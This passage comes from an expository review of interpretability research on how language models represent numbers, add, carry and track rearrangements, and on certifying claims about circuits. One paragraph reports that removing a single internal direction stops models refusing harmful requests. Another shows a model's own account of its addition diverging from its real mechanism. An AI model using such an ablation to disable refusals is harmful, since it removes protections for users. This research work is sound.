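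Morrison and colleagues consider two responses. The test may give the wrong answer in this case, or a network's algorithm may depend on how it learns as well as how it currently computes. The second response is hard to accept if an algorithm is the procedure that gets from an input to an output, because nothing in that procedure changes until the retraining begins. Learning speed can still help predict what a network will learn easily.

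### The cost of establishing a claim

Researchers can often establish a narrower claim about a network without identifying its whole algorithm. He and colleagues calculate how many experiments this takes for a given risk of error. They call a procedure for asserting claims a *certificate* if its probability of asserting a false claim is at most α, which they usually set at 5 per cent.

The number of experiments depends on the *information distance* between the network's actual mechanism θ and the nearest mechanism θ′ that would make the claim false:

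$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta^a \,\|\, P_{\theta'}^a\big).$$

Here *a* is a type of experiment, $w_a$ is the share of trials that use it, and $P_\theta^a$ gives the probabilities of its possible results. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the average evidence per trial for θ over θ′. So *D*\* is the average evidence per trial against the most similar false alternative, with the best mix of experiments.

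If *D*\* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. This is the situation with the recurrent network and the chain when the experimenter sees only the output. If *D*\* is greater than zero, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs an average of at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials, where the logarithm is the natural one. For very small α, the best certificates come close to this minimum.

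Suppose the claim is that swapping a certain set of units has the predicted effect more than 90 per cent of the time. With α at 5 per cent, the formula gives these minimum costs:

| True success rate of the swap | *D*\* | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.071 | 42 |
| 95% | 0.017 | 179 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | About 5,200 |

Close to the threshold, halving the gap means that establishing the claim takes about four times as much effort. At exactly 90 per cent the claim is false, and it would be certified at most 5 per cent of the time.

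He and colleagues applied this to *circuit size*, the smallest number of parts that carry a piece of information. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read six binary digits and keep track of whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. In the test, a network reads 1, 1, 0. The experimenter then replaces the values of some hidden units with those from a run on 1, 0, 0, and the network goes on to read 0, 1, 0. The six digits it read contain three 1s, which is odd. If the first three digits had been 1, 0, 0, there would be two, which is even. If the network answers "even", the replaced units carried the information.

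All 30 networks had perfect accuracy on the task. With a threshold of 90 per cent, ten networks had a circuit of two units, nineteen had a circuit of three and one had a circuit of four. These sizes are exact, because He and colleagues tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of digits. Circuit size also varied among language models. On indirect object identification, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, while five models with the same architecture but a different training recipe needed two each. All six were at least 98.9 per cent accurate.

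An exact calculation is impossible for larger models because there are too many possible prompts. He and colleagues tested seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights on three tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They first searched for promising sets of heads. Before the main test, they registered claims of the form "at most *k* heads are enough" and predicted a range for the number of interventions each would need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89 per cent of the certified claims, the number fell within the predicted range.

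The usual practice is to estimate a circuit's success rate on a fixed batch of prompts and accept the claim if the estimate is above the threshold. In the experiments with GPT-2 models, this led to errors when several circuits had success rates just below the threshold. When claims were false by half a percentage point, this method accepted them 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent with 2,000. The certificates accepted none of these claims in 3,600 attempts.

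Establishing a circuit's exact size also requires testing every smaller set to show that none is enough. Testing all pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. He and colleagues determined the exact size for six of the 16 model-task combinations they tested. In one family of models, naming capitals took exactly two heads in the model with 1.5 billion weights and exactly three in both a smaller and a larger one.

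They also tested a claim about safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. Using at most 200 interventions per model, they certified in five models that removing a single direction from the internal values stops refusals for more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. Without the direction, the models refused at most 1.4 per cent of 572 harmful requests, compared with 65 to 91 per cent before. By the standards of Joshi and colleagues, who discuss the same kind of experiment, this is evidence that the intervention changes refusals under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the direction is the model's only refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new ways of tricking the model.

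Certifying the size of a network's circuit doesn't identify its algorithm either. The parity networks with circuits of two, three and four units may all follow the same procedure, storing "odd" or "even" and switching at every 1, and differ only in how many units they use to store it. Two networks with the same circuit size could also follow different procedures. One might store only "odd" or "even", while another counts the 1s modulo 4, as the counter in the box does with presses of *b*. Swapping the right units would change the answer in the predicted way in both networks. To tell them apart, a researcher would need a separate test of whether the internal state after two 1s differs from the state after none.

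## How language models add numbers and track state

An engineer can use a certified circuit to determine how many attention heads a language model needs to name a country's capital, but not what steps those heads carry out. Several research groups have tried to find the steps that language models use for addition. These models learned to add as a by-product of training to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in ordinary text.

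### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, works out 36 + 59. A neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so they built a *replacement model* that approximates the original with 30 million *features*, units that often respond to one recognisable thing. They then traced which features influence which others on a given prompt. To see what a feature does when the model adds, they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

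The model uses two paths to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding roughly 36 and roughly 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. The other path determines the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 feeds into a feature for sums ending in 5. The model appears to have memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have. Together, the two paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

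To add 36 and 59 on paper, pupils add the 6 and the 9 to get 15, write down the 5, and carry the 1, which they add to the 3 and the 5 to get 95. If they forget the carry, they get 85. The model's procedure replaces the carry with an estimate of the sum, 92, which is closer to 95 than to 85. Both procedures give the same answer as long as the model gets the last digit right and its estimate is within 4 of the true sum.

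The last-digit feature is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, the model can calculate the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Because they made this change in the original model, the result is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the feature to choose the last digit.

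The rest of the account is less certain. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model doesn't explain why the original attends where it does, and it matches the original only with correction terms that nobody can interpret.

### The model's own explanation

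Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before. The explanation is right that the model adds 6 and 9 separately, but the two paths contain no carried 1 and no sum of the tens digits.

The researchers think the model acquired its ability to add and its ability to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, most of which presumably describe the school method. Its procedure for adding came from adjusting the weights until the answers were right, and nothing in that process required the procedure to match the explanations.

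If a model would describe its procedure the same way whichever one it used, its description is not evidence for one procedure over another, just as a sorted list doesn't show which algorithm sorted it.

The problem also occurs outside arithmetic. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites several studies in which models' explanations systematically failed to describe what had determined their decisions, and examines whether training can correct this. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) calls a model's report about itself faithful if it matches what the model does, and grounded if the report and the behaviour it describes share a cause inside the model. In its experiments, models learned certain preferences and then had to report them in a separate conversation. Nobody trained the models to report their preferences, but faithful reports still emerged,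 much later in training than the preferences themselves.

A model's account of how it adds could be correct and still be misleading as evidence. The model might carry the 1 but describe carrying only because textbooks describe it. To test this, a researcher would have to check whether the same internal parts drive both the sum and the description.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined individual neurons in four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems with two numbers, such as 226 − 68, and kept only those the models answered correctly. Each model reads a number such as 226 as a single token.

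Nikankin and colleagues first looked for the parts of each model that matter, by replacing one part's values with those from a different problem. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operator to the last position. Then, in the second half of the model, the *MLP blocks*, which process each position separately, produce the answer at that position. When they set everything outside this circuit to its average value, the circuit kept 96 per cent of the full model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of these later blocks were enough for high performance.

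Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others are active when a single number in the problem has some property, such as being even. Nikankin and colleagues call such rules heuristics, and argue that the model answers by adding up many weak ones.

For 226 − 68, suppose that one neuron raises the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, a second raises those of all even numbers, and a third raises those of all numbers ending in 3 or 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 get a higher score from all three. A fourth neuron raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 160, so 158 gets the highest score without any single neuron having to calculate it.

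A program matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, average accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on problems to which that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per block brought it close to zero.

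These experiments show that the neurons matter for the problems their labels predict. But the 91 per cent is a share of neurons, not of the model's behaviour, and a neuron counted as a match if it overlapped enough with a pattern the researchers had chosen. The researchers acknowledge that people may impose their own categories this way. The heuristics also don't fully explain the model's mistakes. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, though their total support for the correct answer was slightly lower.

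### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started with how models represent numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. Inside all three, they found that a number *a* has a position on several circles and along a line:

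$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

with one cosine and one sine for each value of *T*, so nine values in all. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use that name for the whole structure. The table gives the positions of the numbers in 36 + 59.

| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
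| Circle of 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Circle of 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Circle of 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 |

On each circle, the position of the sum can be found by modular addition from the positions of the two numbers being added. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models do this with the Clock, an algorithm known from small networks trained on modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices of both numbers to the last token position, MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and MLP blocks 19 to 27 convert it into an answer.

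To test the helix, researchers ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its internal values for the first number with the values the helix predicts for a different number. This raised the score of the new correct answer by 86 per cent of the increase produced by inserting the model's real values for that number. A general statistical summary achieved 73 per cent. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the model's internal values did roughly as much harm as removing the values entirely.

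GPT-J got 80 per cent of the prompts right when all but about 1 per cent of its neurons were fixed at their average values. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the input to each of the remaining neurons as a sum of waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. Replacing the real inputs with these sums preserved about 75 per cent of the performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step, in which blocks 14 to 18 combine two helices into one. They suspect the model uses the trigonometric identities of the Clock, but the helix of the sum is only the result of that step and does not show how the model computed it. The Pizza procedure also gets from two points on a circle to the angle of their sum. In Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, the helix of the sum explained less than in the other two. The researchers think this model probably uses a modified procedure.

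When GPT-J gave a wrong answer, it was too low by exactly 10 in 45.7 per cent of cases and too high by 10 in 27.9 per cent, so the last digit was usually right. Forgotten carries do not seem to explain these errors, because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark place the fault in the final conversion to an answer, because the model's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10.

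### Whether the accounts conflict

The titles of the two papers suggest opposite conclusions. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. Much of it comes from describing the models at different levels. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the models represent numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what single neurons respond to.

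The same neuron can fit both descriptions. Suppose its input is cos(2π(*s* − 5)/10), a wave in the sum *s*, and it is active only when the input is above 0.9. The wave reaches 1 when *s* ends in 5 but only 0.81 when *s* ends in 4 or 6, so the neuron is active only for sums ending in 5 and works as a heuristic for detecting them. A neuron with the slower wave cos(2π(*s* − 95)/100) and the same threshold is active for sums from 88 to 102. It is active again from 188, so other neurons would have to rule those sums out. Together the two neurons pick out 95, much as the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku do.

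In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 in the ordinary way to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It computes the sum using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 12. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in one MLP block, about 0.2 per cent of the block, and found that the same neurons were used in all the tasks they studied. The neurons form separate clusters, each computing the sum for a wave with a different period. In this model, at least, describing the addition in terms of neurons is compatible with describing it in terms of trigonometry.

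*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) also combines the accounts, citing both Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark as evidence that general-purpose models represent numbers on several circles. Nikankin and colleagues had accepted that waves play a part, but regarded the wave account as only partial.

They still disagree about whether to call the whole mechanism an algorithm. The answer depends largely on the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. If the MLP blocks multiply sines and cosines as the identities require, the model has one rule for every pair of numbers. But the same helix could also come from hundreds of neurons that each handle some of the possible inputs, with no such rule, in which case "a bag of heuristics" would be the better description.

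The algorithm may also differ between operations. Nikankin and colleagues found that around 45 per cent of the neurons important for one operation were important only for that operation. The helix explained less about multiplication and whole-number division than about addition and subtraction. Some models may also process digits separately. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Baeumel and colleagues found distinct circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token.

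### Carries in longer sums

Two-digit sums need at most one carry into the tens. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to work out the carry into each digit before it has written the digits to its right.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the *carry potential*, and then rounds it down to a whole number. If $r_1$ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, $r_2$ the sum two columns to the right, and so on, the potential is

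$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

For the hundreds column of 145 + 254, this gives 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, so there is no carry and the answer is 399. For 145 + 255 it gives 0.9 + 0.10 = 1.00, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 400. A small error in the estimate could turn the first answer into 499 or the second into 300.

The model's errors fit this account. Most are digits that are off by one, and they cluster where the potential is close to a whole number. The internal values in the model's last layer also change gradually as the potential rises. If the model stored only a finished carry, these values would probably form separate groups. The model seems to turn a rough quantity into an exact digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with its estimate of 92.

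Wen and colleagues could read both the column sum and the potential from the model's internal values. They recovered many correct answers by requiring the two to agree, so the model contained the information needed for those answers even though its output was wrong. But an outside program made these corrections, so they don't prove that the model itself rounds a potential. Most of the analysis also concerns the last layer, after the main calculation.

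Carrying remains a weak point in the evidence. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points to strong evidence that carries are difficult even for frontier and reasoning models. Because every general method of addition must handle carries in some form, the paper questions whether the circuits found so far are the only ones involved, or even central to how the models add.

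### Keeping track of rearrangements

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) compares two complete candidate procedures for *state tracking*, which means keeping up with a situation as it changes. The models read a series of rearrangements of three or five objects and had to give the order of the objects after each one. Unlike in the earlier studies of addition, the researchers chose the task and trained models on it, some from scratch and others after ordinary training on text. Most experiments used Pythia-160M and sequences of 100 rearrangements.

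Three objects start in the order ABC. Someone swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2, then 2 and 3. A person would probably follow the swaps one at a time: BAC, BCA, CBA, CAB. Li and colleagues found no evidence that the models do this. A transformer that handled one more rearrangement in each layer would need 100 layers for 100 rearrangements, and Pythia-160M has 12.

Some models instead behave as if they use the *associative algorithm*, which combines neighbouring rearrangements before applying them. The first two swaps together move the first object to the end, and so do the last two, so ABC becomes BCA and then CAB. Each layer can double the number of rearrangements combined, so seven layers are enough to combine 100.

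Other models fit the *parity-associative algorithm*, which first works out whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Here there are four swaps, and an even number can produce only ABC, BCA or CAB. The model then combines neighbouring rearrangements, as in the associative algorithm, to get the information that distinguishes these three, such as which object is last. If B is last, the order must be CAB.

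Li and colleagues told the two apart with several tests, which gave consistent results.

| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Can a simple formula read odd or even from the internal values? | Never, or only in the last layer | Yes, from early layers onwards |
| Do some attention heads favour rearrangements with an odd number of swaps? | None found | Yes, in the first few layers |
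| What fails first on longer sequences? | Order and parity fail at the same length | Order fails before parity |
| What does the model learn first? | Both together | Parity, then the full order |

They also changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, ran the model on the altered version, and restored the original internal values for the beginning of the sequence at one layer. In both types of model, the stretch they had to restore to recover the original answer grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as expected if each layer combines longer stretches. In the parity-associative models, there was also a range of layers where restoring the values recovered part of the answer but not whether it was odd or even.

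The two types can be equally accurate at the lengths they were trained on, but the associative models, like the two-stage sorting networks, were generally more accurate on longer sequences.

The order of the training data alone could change which algorithm a model learned. Architecture and starting weights mattered more than size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained, and towards the parity-associative one otherwise.

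Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned by first training it on another task. Models first trained to predict only parity (odd or even) then learned the parity-associative algorithm, including Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Models that started from scratch always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict the next item in artificial documents in which some rearrangements tended to appear together. Training first on completely random documents or on short sequences made no difference. Of five GPT-2 models trained first on short sequences, two learned the associative algorithm and three the parity-associative one.

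Li and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient conditions for a model to be using an algorithm, so a model that passes might use something more complicated. They also did not recover every step of the parity-associative procedure. With three objects, the models that use it sort the six possible orders into three pairs, each with one odd and one even order, but the pairs differ between training runs. It is unclear how the models combine this information from one layer to the next. They may do so partly with memorised cases, which would help to explain why these models do worse on longer sequences.

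Many other state-tracking problems can in principle be translated into rearrangements of five objects, but a language model may not make that translation when it follows the characters in a story or the variables in a program. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use either procedure in those tasks.
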